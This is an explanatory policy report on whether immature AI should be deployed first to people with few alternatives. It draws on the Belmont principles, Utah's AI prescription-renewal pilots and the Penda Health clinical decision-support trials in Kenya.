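# Is It Fair to Deploy Immature AI First to People with the Fewest Alternatives?

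## The dispute and the background it needs

Companies, charities and governments now offer artificial intelligence (AI) for work that used to require a trained person, such as diagnosing an illness, prescribing a drug, driving a taxi or deciding a welfare claim. They often begin with the people whom existing services reach worst, including homeless patients, rural residents, patients at clinics in poor countries, disabled travellers and welfare claimants. These people may gain the most from an early service because they have so little without it, but they may also suffer the most from its errors because they have less to fall back on. People disagree about whether it is fair for them to go first.

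Bill Gates thinks AI should reach Africa from the early stages of its development. Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, one of the largest funders of global health, argued for this in a speech in Rwanda on 22 July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He expects that if nobody intervenes, companies will follow the customers who can pay and AI will benefit "a very narrow part of the world", which he called a great injustice. He argued that the need is greatest in Africa, which has, in his words, the most overloaded health workforce in the world, and that tools to help those workers make decisions would save many lives. If he is right, people will also die if Africa has to wait until rich countries have had their turn. Gates (2026), in *A big announcement on AI in Africa*, had already said in January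 that people in poorer places "shouldn't have to wait decades for new technologies to reach them".

Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician who directs the organisation Health Justice, took the opposite side in the Guardian that same month. LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*, an article about a company that uses AI to diagnose homeless people, quotes their Guardian piece: "We should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes". Critics of such schemes argue that the vulnerability of homeless patients is a reason to give them a human clinician. Goodridge and Blackstock's objection depends largely on the word "experiment", which implies that the service is still being tested and that poor patients are the test subjects.

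Both complaints could be true at once. Poor people might encounter AI early, while it still makes many mistakes, and then wait years for the version that works. The first AI they encounter might also be used against them. Amirfar (2025), an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital that serves poor patients, recalls in *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* that such hospitals and their patients were often the last to benefit from electronic health records, new diagnostic technology and telemedicine. Amirfar sees a similar pattern forming with AI, with insurers already using it to deny claims while the hospitals that treat these patients struggle to afford comparable tools.

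Neither side entirely ignores the other's worry. In August 2026 Gates asked how to protect the people most vulnerable to AI's harms, but ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026) notes that his foundation puts less money into safeguards than into spreading the benefits. Stella Tran, who studies AI companies for an investment fund of the California Health Care Foundation, told the LAist article's reporters that leaving out the providers who serve vulnerable patients would send the benefits to wealthy communities. She concluded that those providers should help test the technology and write its safety rules, which is much more demanding than just using it early.

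### Immature AI, first users and people with few alternatives

In this report, immature AI means an AI service that nobody has yet shown to be safe and effective in the setting where people use it, even if it scores well on tests. The definition includes the setting because a system that works in one place may not work in another, so the same system can be mature in Boston and immature in Kigali. Tran warned that an algorithm that makes accurate diagnoses in Los Angeles might do worse in the San Francisco Bay Area. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that AI has to perform well in all local languages and that it currently does so in English and, to some extent, Mandarin. The foundation is spending about $100 million on data sets to change this.

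First users are the people who receive a service while its errors are still being discovered. They need not be the first people ever to receive it. If a clinic adopts a three-year-old tool in a language that nobody has tried it in, the clinic's patients are first users.

People with few alternatives are those who, without the AI service, would get much worse service, wait a long time or get no service at all. Gates's most frequent example is Rwanda. According to his figures, reported in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the country has one health worker per 1,000 people, the World Health Organization recommends four, and closing the gap would take 180 years at the present pace of hiring and training. In a survey of homeless Californians that LAist cites, only 39% had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had gone without needed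 medical care in the previous six months.

Not everyone with few alternatives is poor, though. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes a Massachusetts patient who was running out of blood pressure medicine when the state's largest hospital chain wrote that none of its primary care providers were taking new patients in person. The letter ended with a link to an AI-supported programme. Both this patient and a villager in Rwanda have few options, and other people's decisions partly determine how many. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that Suzman, speaking of his own foundation's work, conceded that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

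### How much the AI decides

"AI in health care" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in who makes the decision. Three degrees of autonomy are worth keeping apart:

1. AI advises a professional, who decides. Horizon 1000, a programme in which the Gates Foundation and the AI company OpenAI aim to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, takes this form. A health worker might consult the tool about a complicated treatment guideline. Gates promises that the tools "will support health workers, not replace them".
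2. A professional signs off the AI's decision. In the street clinics of Akido Labs in California, an outreach worker without medical training puts the AI's questions to a homeless patient, the AI proposes a diagnosis and a prescription, and a doctor elsewhere approves or changes them, usually the same day.
3. AI decides alone. A taxi without a driver is the plainest case. In health, screening for tuberculosis comes close in places with nobody to read the chest X-rays. If you want someone or something to interpret the images there, "there is no alternative", as a speaker put it in Devex's *Low resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*. Even then the AI does not decide everything, since a positive screening result normally leads to a further test before any treatment.

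Advice and sign-off are easy to confuse in practice, and a human formally makes the final decision in both. But a nurse who asks a tool for advice has seen the patient and usually has her own opinion, whereas a remote doctor who signs off a prescription starts from the AI's recommendation and whatever the outreach worker thought to record. How much the doctor's signature protects the patient depends on how often the doctor has the time and information to disagree.

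This matters most for people with few alternatives. AI is attractive in a Rwandan clinic or a homeless encampment because professionals are scarce, but that scarcity also leaves fewer people to catch the AI's mistakes. So there is more pressure to give AI autonomy in the places where checking its work would be most useful.

Politicians tend not to make this distinction. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care", according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. WBHM's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, called AI avatars the best way to help some rural communities, "whether you want it or not". An AI nurse or avatar could work at any of the three degrees,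 so a wary rural patient has good reason to ask which one is on offer.

### Benefit, risk and knowledge

An early deployment provides benefits, such as care, transport or a quicker decision. It also creates risks, because the service still has errors that nobody has found. Developers learn from the deployment what those errors are and how to fix them. This knowledge is easy to overlook because users don't receive it directly, but developers want it badly and can get much of it only by putting the service in front of real people. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the African programme as a "pilot" and looks forward to "learning openly along the way".

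Most of the knowledge gained from early deployment helps people who come later. Suppose that in a district without doctors, 50 of every 1,000 sick people need a hospital and never get there. Staff start using an AI triage tool that finds some of them but wrongly sends 30 of its first 1,000 patients home. The staff notice the pattern, the developer fixes the fault, and the tool then misses 10 in every 1,000. Compared with having no tool, 20 fewer people are missed in the first thousand and 40 fewer in each later thousand. The developer could make the fix behind that improvement only because of what happened to the first group.

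Whether that is unfair depends a good deal on who the later patients are, which the arithmetic leaves out. If they live in the same district, the community has put up with a bad first year in return for a better service afterwards, and many people would accept that for themselves. If they are insured patients in another country, and the district loses the tool when the pilot money runs out, then richer patients benefit from mistakes made on poor ones. Gates's complaint is mainly about who gets the benefit, while Goodridge and Blackstock's is about who carries the risk. Both sides give less attention to where the knowledge gained is used.

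### Research ethics and the Belmont principles

Medicine faced this problem long before AI. Research ethics is the set of principles and rules for studies on human beings. Its central difficulty is that these studies put some people at risk so that others can benefit from what researchers learn. The modern codes began with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trials of doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, a domestic scandal was decisive in shaping the rules.

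In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began a study to record the effects of untreated syphilis. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* reports that the study began with 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. The researchers did not obtain the men's informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical examinations, free meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis and was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it. The study continued until 1972, when an Associated Press story led the government to appoint a panel, which found the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were meagre compared with the known risks to the men. A lawsuit ended in a $10 million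 settlement in 1974.

That same year Congress set up a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The result was *The Belmont Report* (Department of Health and Human Services, HHS, 1979), named after the conference centre where the commission met. The report rests on three principles.

Under the principle of respect for persons, researchers should treat people as capable of making their own decisions and protect those whose capacity to do so is reduced. In practice this means informed consent, for which the commission required information, comprehension and a voluntary choice. The two duties can conflict, as they do for prisoners, a case the commission called a dilemma and did not resolve. Barring prisoners from volunteering denies them a choice, but prison may pressure them into choices they would not otherwise make.

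The commission understood beneficence as an obligation to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. To meet this obligation, researchers assess risks and benefits systematically. The commission recognized that avoiding harm requires knowing what is harmful, and that finding out may put someone at risk.

Justice concerns who ought to receive the benefits of research and who ought to bear its burdens, and the commission drew from it a set of rules on choosing research subjects. It described two kinds of injustice, which are denying people, without good reason, a benefit to which they are entitled, and unduly imposing a burden on them. Gates accuses the world of the first, and Goodridge and Blackstock accuse AI companies of the second, so both sides can appeal to the same principle. Deciding between them requires knowing what poor patients are entitled to and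 when a burden becomes undue, but the Belmont Report gives no formula for either. The commission also did not rank its three principles.

Tuskegee is an imperfect guide to the AI cases because its researchers withheld a treatment that worked, whereas an AI clinic offers patients something they did not have before. The commission cited a closer precedent from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens of research and the improved care went mainly to private patients. The ward patients may well have received some useful treatment, but the division of burdens and benefits was still unjust.

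AI deployments usually fall outside the formal rules that grew out of this history, because those rules apply to research. The Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge, usually under a written protocol. It defines practice as interventions that aim solely to help a particular patient or client and have a reasonable expectation of success. A company or clinic that launches an AI service as care, with no protocol or hypothesis, will normally classify it as practice, even if the service is largely untried. The report partly supports this classification. It says that novelty alone does not make a procedure research, but also that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage. People also dispute whether such a launch is in effect an experiment. Outside medicine, the rules give even less guidance.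 The commission behind the report noted that social experiments might raise quite different problems and left policy on them to a successor body, so the report does not settle what rules apply when a welfare office tries out an algorithm on its claimants.

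## The argument that early AI is better than nothing

Gates's case for going early, like much of what AI companies say about poorly served patients, rests on a simple argument. These people have little or no care, an imperfect AI would be better than that, and so it would be wrong to make them wait. Luis Wenus, who runs Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, thinks AI will matter most when "it helps people get care they otherwise would not receive", according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Written out, the argument has three premises:

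1. Without the AI service, these people would get little or nothing.
2. The AI service is, on balance, better for them than that.
3. It is wrong to withhold something that makes people better off and wrongs no one else.

So someone should offer them the AI service. This conclusion also depends on the rarely stated assumption that offering the service wrongs no one else. That assumption can be false if the AI replaces something other people were using.

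### Four things to compare the AI with

"Little or nothing" covers very different situations. Take a woman in a rural county whose blood pressure prescription has run out. You could compare an AI that offers to renew it with any of these:

1. Nothing. She stops taking the drug.
2. The service she now gets. Her pharmacist gives her an emergency supply, or she waits several weeks for an appointment.
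3. The best service the same money could buy. This might be a nurse on a telephone line who can renew prescriptions.
4. The service well-off people get. A doctor who knows her looks at her recent blood tests and renews the prescription that day.

The right comparison depends on the question. A person deciding whether to use the AI tonight needs to know the factual baseline, which is what she would have if nobody offered it. That is either nothing or her present service, depending on where she lives and what she can afford. A government deciding whether to pay for the AI should ask what else the money would buy. The care that well-off people get is relevant to whether the whole arrangement is fair, but it is a poor test of a single service, because many places would have no clinic if every clinic had to match the country's best hospital before opening.

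Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) write in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that people have a right to the same standard of health in rich and poor countries, and in cities and the countryside, but that what each state must do now depends on its resources. On that view, a state must keep moving towards the care that well-off patients get, and a cheaper service can be acceptable while it does so.

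### A worked example

Even a fairly accurate AI can be no better than nothing, so Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks.

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It finds 80 of the 100, and it also raises 90 false alarms among the healthy. Count each treated case as a benefit of 1 and each false alarm as a cost of 0.2, for the worry, the travel and perhaps some unnecessary drugs. Finding a case does no good unless somebody treats it, so let *t* be the share of the cases found that the local health service can treat. The net benefit of the AI is

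80*t* − (90 × 0.2) = 80*t* − 18.

This is above zero only if *t* is greater than 18/80, or 0.225. In a district that can treat just one in five of the cases it finds, people would be better off on balance without the screening.

Suppose the district already has a small clinic that finds 50 of the 100 cases with no false alarms, and the AI replaces it. The clinic is worth 50*t*. The AI is better only if 80*t* − 18 is greater than 50*t*, which requires *t* to be above 0.6. If *t* is 0.4, the AI is worth 14 and the clinic 20, so the AI is better than nothing but the district is worse off after the replacement.

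The other two comparisons need more invented numbers. Suppose that the same money would pay for a team of nurses who find 60 cases with 10 false alarms, and that well-off people have a service that finds and treats 95 cases, with 5 false alarms.

| The AI compared with | Net benefit of the alternative | The AI is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | *t* is above 0.225 |
| The present clinic | 50*t* | *t* is above 0.6 |
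| Nurses for the same money | 60*t* − 2 | *t* is above 0.8 |
| The service well-off people get | 94 | never (the AI reaches 62 at most) |

The thresholds depend heavily on what happens after the AI raises an alarm. If a cheap second test catches most of the mistakes and cuts the harm of a false alarm to 0.05, the AI is better than no service once *t* passes about 0.06 and better than the clinic once it passes 0.15. A shortage of treatment has the opposite effect. If the district has drugs for only 40 people, the clinic already finds enough patients to use them all, so the AI adds false alarms without curing anyone else. An early AI service is therefore most useful where finding the problem is the bottleneck, but many of the poorest places have other bottlenecks too.

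An "on balance" judgment also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. At a *t* of 0.4, 32 sick people get treatment and 90 healthy people get a false alarm. The total is positive, but saying that the AI makes "these people" better off would wrongly suggest that each of them gained.

### Withholding, permitting and paying

The third premise sounds hardest to deny, partly because "withhold" suggests refusing to provide a remedy that works. But a government might forbid an AI service, allow it, or pay for it, and these need different justifications. If it forbids the service, it owes a reason to the patients who want to use it. If it declines to pay, it may be spending the money on something that would help them more.

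Prince and colleagues argue that states must not restrict medical AI unnecessarily and may have to invest in it, because people's right to health grows as better care becomes feasible. But the AI must significantly improve patients' outcomes, and states may choose other means that achieve the same benefits. They also concede that poor care can be worse than none, because it can lead to wrong diagnoses and improper treatment.

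Immature AI has not yet met the condition about outcomes, so the right to health, as Prince and colleagues understand it, gives people a claim only to AI that has passed its tests. For AI that hasn't, their argument supports at most a careful trial, which is what Utah says it is running.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that an AI from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. No US state had approved such a programme before, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Utah used a regulatory sandbox, in which a government waives rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs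 the sandbox.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, with Doctronic's proposal attached. In arguing its case, the company cited a shortage of providers. It wrote that all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some rural counties have no providers at all.

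A patient who wants a renewal confirms her identity and photographs the label of her old prescription. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database. A chatbot then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other drugs. If it finds no problem, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor. The agreement covers 192 medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

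The AI gains autonomy in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after the AI has issued it. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The first users therefore have the most protection, and the risk rises for the patients just after them.

Premise 1 holds only partly here. To use the service, a patient needs an existing prescription, so some clinician has already seen her. A person with undiagnosed high blood pressure gets nothing from it. Doctronic also sells video visits with doctors for $39 and told the state that it had more than 100 doctors in Utah, so a patient with a phone and $39 could see one of them instead of using the AI. Saving $35 and some waiting may well decide whether a poor patient keeps taking her pills, but the AI is then a cheaper and faster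 alternative to an existing service.

Premise 2 had little support when the programme began. Doctronic pointed to a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which its AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company's own scientists wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it. The study also tested the AI on diagnosing new complaints, not on deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. However, Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, pointed out that renewals are unpaid work for prescribers who already have too much of it, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thought the pilot deserved analysis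 rather than outright dismissal.

### The doctors object

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the programme only after it was live. On 20 April it asked for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, they warned, people might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

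The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was approving every renewal and patients were already getting the standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, summed up the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

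The officials' answer was sound for the first phase, because suspending the programme would protect few patients while a doctor signs every renewal. But the board objected to a system designed to operate later without that doctor, and the safety of the first phase does not show whether the third will be safe.

On 6 May the state gave a better answer to critics who had asked why an AI should renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's full medical record, which might contain a recent kidney test or a new diagnosis. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described how people in the United States already get renewals. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies have for years renewed drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Utah pharmacists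 can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission. The office argued that requiring a full record would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary channels don't meet.

Much of the dispute is over this choice of comparison. The board described how a careful doctor should renew a prescription, which is close to what well-off patients get, while the office described how renewals usually happen. Both descriptions could be accurate, and an AI could fall short of the board's standard while doing no worse than the usual process.

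The comparison with actual practice has weak points, and the office admitted several. It had little national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while a chatbot does neither. The pilot also treats chronic disease, where missing records matter most.

The office then considered three rules:

1. The AI may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
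2. Doctronic must recommend one or the other, but a patient may decline both and give a reason.
3. Nothing changes.

It chose the second option, using the better-than-nothing argument against a safeguard. It warned that the strict rule could exclude people without a doctor, who might gain the most from the pilot. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah's adults don't have a doctor.

This argument has limited force because the strict rule came with a free appointment. A patient with no doctor and no record could still have used the service after talking to a clinician, which would arguably have given her more than the AI alone. The rule would have excluded people who refused the appointment or couldn't manage it, some of them for good reasons, but they are a much smaller group than everyone without a doctor.

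The office also relied on the claim that the list of medicines already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same document, it proposed requiring blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone and on several blood thinners, and asked Doctronic to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital. It also now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance past the first phase. Outside criticism evidently made the pilot safer without closing it, which suggests that the options were not limited to this AI or nothing.

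Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board, arguing that shortages of professionals are serious but cannot justify weakening the safeguards on patients' safety. As a general rule this is too strong, because people can also die when a safeguard leaves them without their medicine. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking drugs as prescribed. But that number is weak evidence of what faster renewals would achieve. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. His examples include not being able to afford the medicine, and the AI doesn't lower the price of the drug itself.

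### What the first five months showed

In results Utah published in May, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI sent the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

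At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations, and both doctors would question about 22. Those 22 patients would not necessarily be harmed, but in the third phase most of their renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

These numbers are encouraging, but the test was weak because the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so if it failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the reviewer usually would not know.

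It is also unclear how much agreement is enough. Doctronic's proposal lists the rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. For a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce required agreement above 98% in the first 250 requests and above 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% on first review and its 97% would both fall short of that standard.

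More importantly, agreement with a doctor shows that the AI does roughly what a doctor would have done, but not that patients who used it were better off than they would otherwise have been, which is what premise 2 requires. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents. It had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. That order makes sense for safety, but it means the state will learn whether the AI helps people only after doctors have stopped approving each renewal in advance.

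No one has shown who the users are, either. Nearly four in five adults in Utah have a primary care provider (22.1% do not), so a service open to every adult with a smartphone may mostly save time for people who already have a doctor. That would be a good reason to offer it, but it isn't the reason Doctronic gave.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

The Doctronic agreement ran until October 2026, when the state would have to decide whether to extend it. By then Utah had gone further. In its April letter, the state had reassured the Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. In October, Nolla Health announced that its AI would start new prescriptions for adults with acne, using creams and gels from an approved list. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, two doctors must approve every prescription before it is issued. In the second, the AI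 issues prescriptions to 500 patients and doctors review them afterwards. Later, doctors will check only a sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Utah also approved two more companies, August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor exercises.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an AI tool after a government or hospital has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. The acne pilot doesn't quite fit that description, because it has its own agreement and a working group of the Medical Licensing Board now discusses such proposals before approval. Still, within nine months Utah went from letting AI renew doctors' prescriptions to letting it write initial ones, with little evidence yet on whether the renewals had helped anyone.

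Starting with acne is sensible but a little awkward for the better-than-nothing argument. Utah says that the greater and less reversible the harm from a wrong answer, the less willing it is to test an AI there. So it begins with mild conditions, where going without care is also least harmful. Nolla Health aims to widen access to care in a country where about one in three people live in a "health-care desert", according to ASCO AI in Oncology. But those people most need help with problems such as heart failure and dangerous pregnancies. The better-than-nothing argument is strongest for these cases, but a cautious regulator will leave them until last because a mistake would do the most damage.

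### The baseline is itself a choice

A rural county has few doctors partly because of what governments decided to pay for, and the same governments now offer the AI. The discussion so far has treated the alternative to the AI as fixed. If these governments could have provided something better, they can too easily defend the AI by pointing to how bad things are without it.

The US Rural Health Transformation Program puts $50 billion of federal money into rural health care, and many states are spending part of their share on AI, according to KFF Health News. Kennedy's AI nurses and Oz's avatars show how much officials hope AI can do in these places. KFF Health News notes that several reports found little evidence that AI improves access to care or patients' health in rural areas, and that it is unclear how well states will track the results.

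Because the programme has $50 billion to spend, AI should be compared with what else the money could buy, rather than with nothing. A state that buys an AI nurse can't spend the same money on a human nurse or a van to take patients to the nearest hospital. In the Utah sandbox, the state mainly waived a rule and the company paid most of the costs, so Utah only had to ask whether the AI would leave patients better off. A state that spends public money on AI also has to show that it would do more good than the alternatives. In the worked example, this requirement raised the necessary share of treatable cases from 0.225 to 0.8.

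AI can displace existing care even when no service closes. A hospital may leave a job unfilled because the AI seems to cover the work. A patient who can renew her pills by phone may also skip the appointment where a doctor would have noticed that they no longer suit her. To guard against such missed appointments, Utah limits how many times the AI can renew a drug before a clinician must see the patient.

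AI can also give people more of the human care they already have. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told KFF Health News that AI was already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. If that keeps a rural doctor from leaving, patients have more human care than they would have had without AI. Tara Haffner told the same reporters in Hot Springs, South Dakota, that she wanted her health care to stay between her and her doctor. She evidently has a doctor, and AI that does the paperwork might give her more of that doctor's time. An AI nurse that took over the appointments would leave her with less of the care she wants, however much it helped a neighbour who had nobody.

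### "No doctors are coming"

Defenders of early AI can fairly reply that money can't produce doctors quickly, because doctors take many years to train and can choose where to live. Gates said Rwanda would take 180 years to close the gap at the present pace. Utah has already tried some of the obvious remedies. Doctronic's proposal notes that the state had extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, and that the problems remained. A patient who runs out of heart medicine this month can't wait for a doctor who might arrive in ten years. Even if the government should have acted long ago, refusing her the AI punishes her for the government's failure.

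This argument seems right for the patient and for the nurse or charity trying to help her. They can't change the supply of doctors, so they should compare the AI with the care she would get without it. The argument is less convincing from a health secretary, because an official who controls the budget and says that no doctors are coming is partly describing a plan.

The reply also rules out only doctors as an alternative to AI. Many renewal problems have ordinary solutions that require neither AI nor a new doctor. Utah's emergency refills usually cover about 30 days, and the state could let pharmacists supply more. Doctors could also write prescriptions that last a year, which would save a physician two hours a day, according to an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's own proposal. A fair test of Doctronic's service would compare it with these options.

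Time matters too. In the worked example, suppose the district can treat 40% of the cases found, so the AI is worth 14 a year and the clinic 20, but the clinic cannot open for five years. Using the AI until then is clearly best, since 14 a year is better than nothing. But suppose the AI's arrival leads officials to cancel the clinic. The district stays ahead of one that waited five years without care for its clinic until about year 17, then falls behind by another 6 every year. So a long wait for doctors is a good reason to offer the AI now, provided that officials still build the clinic.

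## Evidence on whether people with the least care gain the most

Gates and the companies that serve poor patients assume that AI helps most where care is scarcest. This is plausible, because AI may have more mistakes to correct in a clinic with one overworked nurse than in a hospital full of specialists. But the clinic may also be unable to act on good advice. Finding out which effect is larger requires testing, and since 2020 researchers have tested AI in several poor or underserved places.

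### Two studies at Penda Health

The most thorough tests took place at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In 2025 Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

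In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the rollout by comparing 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

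In the first month after the tool was installed, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The larger drop came after Penda's managers coached the clinicians and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

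*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a later, stricter test, a cluster-randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomized clinicians rather than patients because clinicians could apply what they learned from the AI to patients in the group without it. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

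After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although these raw figures make AI look slightly harmful. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another contributing 90 with AI and 585 without.

AI can reduce failures at every clinic and still look worse overall if the AI group includes more of the sicker patients. Suppose AI cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients, and from 1% to 0.8% at a clinic with healthier ones. If the AI group has 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 400 at the second, and the other group has 400 and 1,000, failures come to 2.4% with AI and 1.9% without.

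The adjusted result was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with odds of failure anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The average estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. AI Consult may therefore have a useful benefit or none, but a large increase in failures is unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The trial was also too small to compare rare harms such as death, since only six patients died across both groups.

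The model cost 4 cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so even a small benefit could be worth having. If it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8, not counting the computers, the records system and the coaching.

### How fewer errors can leave patients no better off

The main reason is that most errors in primary care do not stop people from recovering. Korom and colleagues' results imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered the follow-up call felt better. Giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold counts as an error, but the cold goes away anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even much better reasoning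 may change outcomes only slightly in conditions that clear up with little help.

So a tool can prevent many errors but few treatment failures. The tool at Penda prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a failed treatment, the tool prevented about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits, or seven among all the trial's AI patients. A trial of that size could not distinguish a difference of seven failures from chance.

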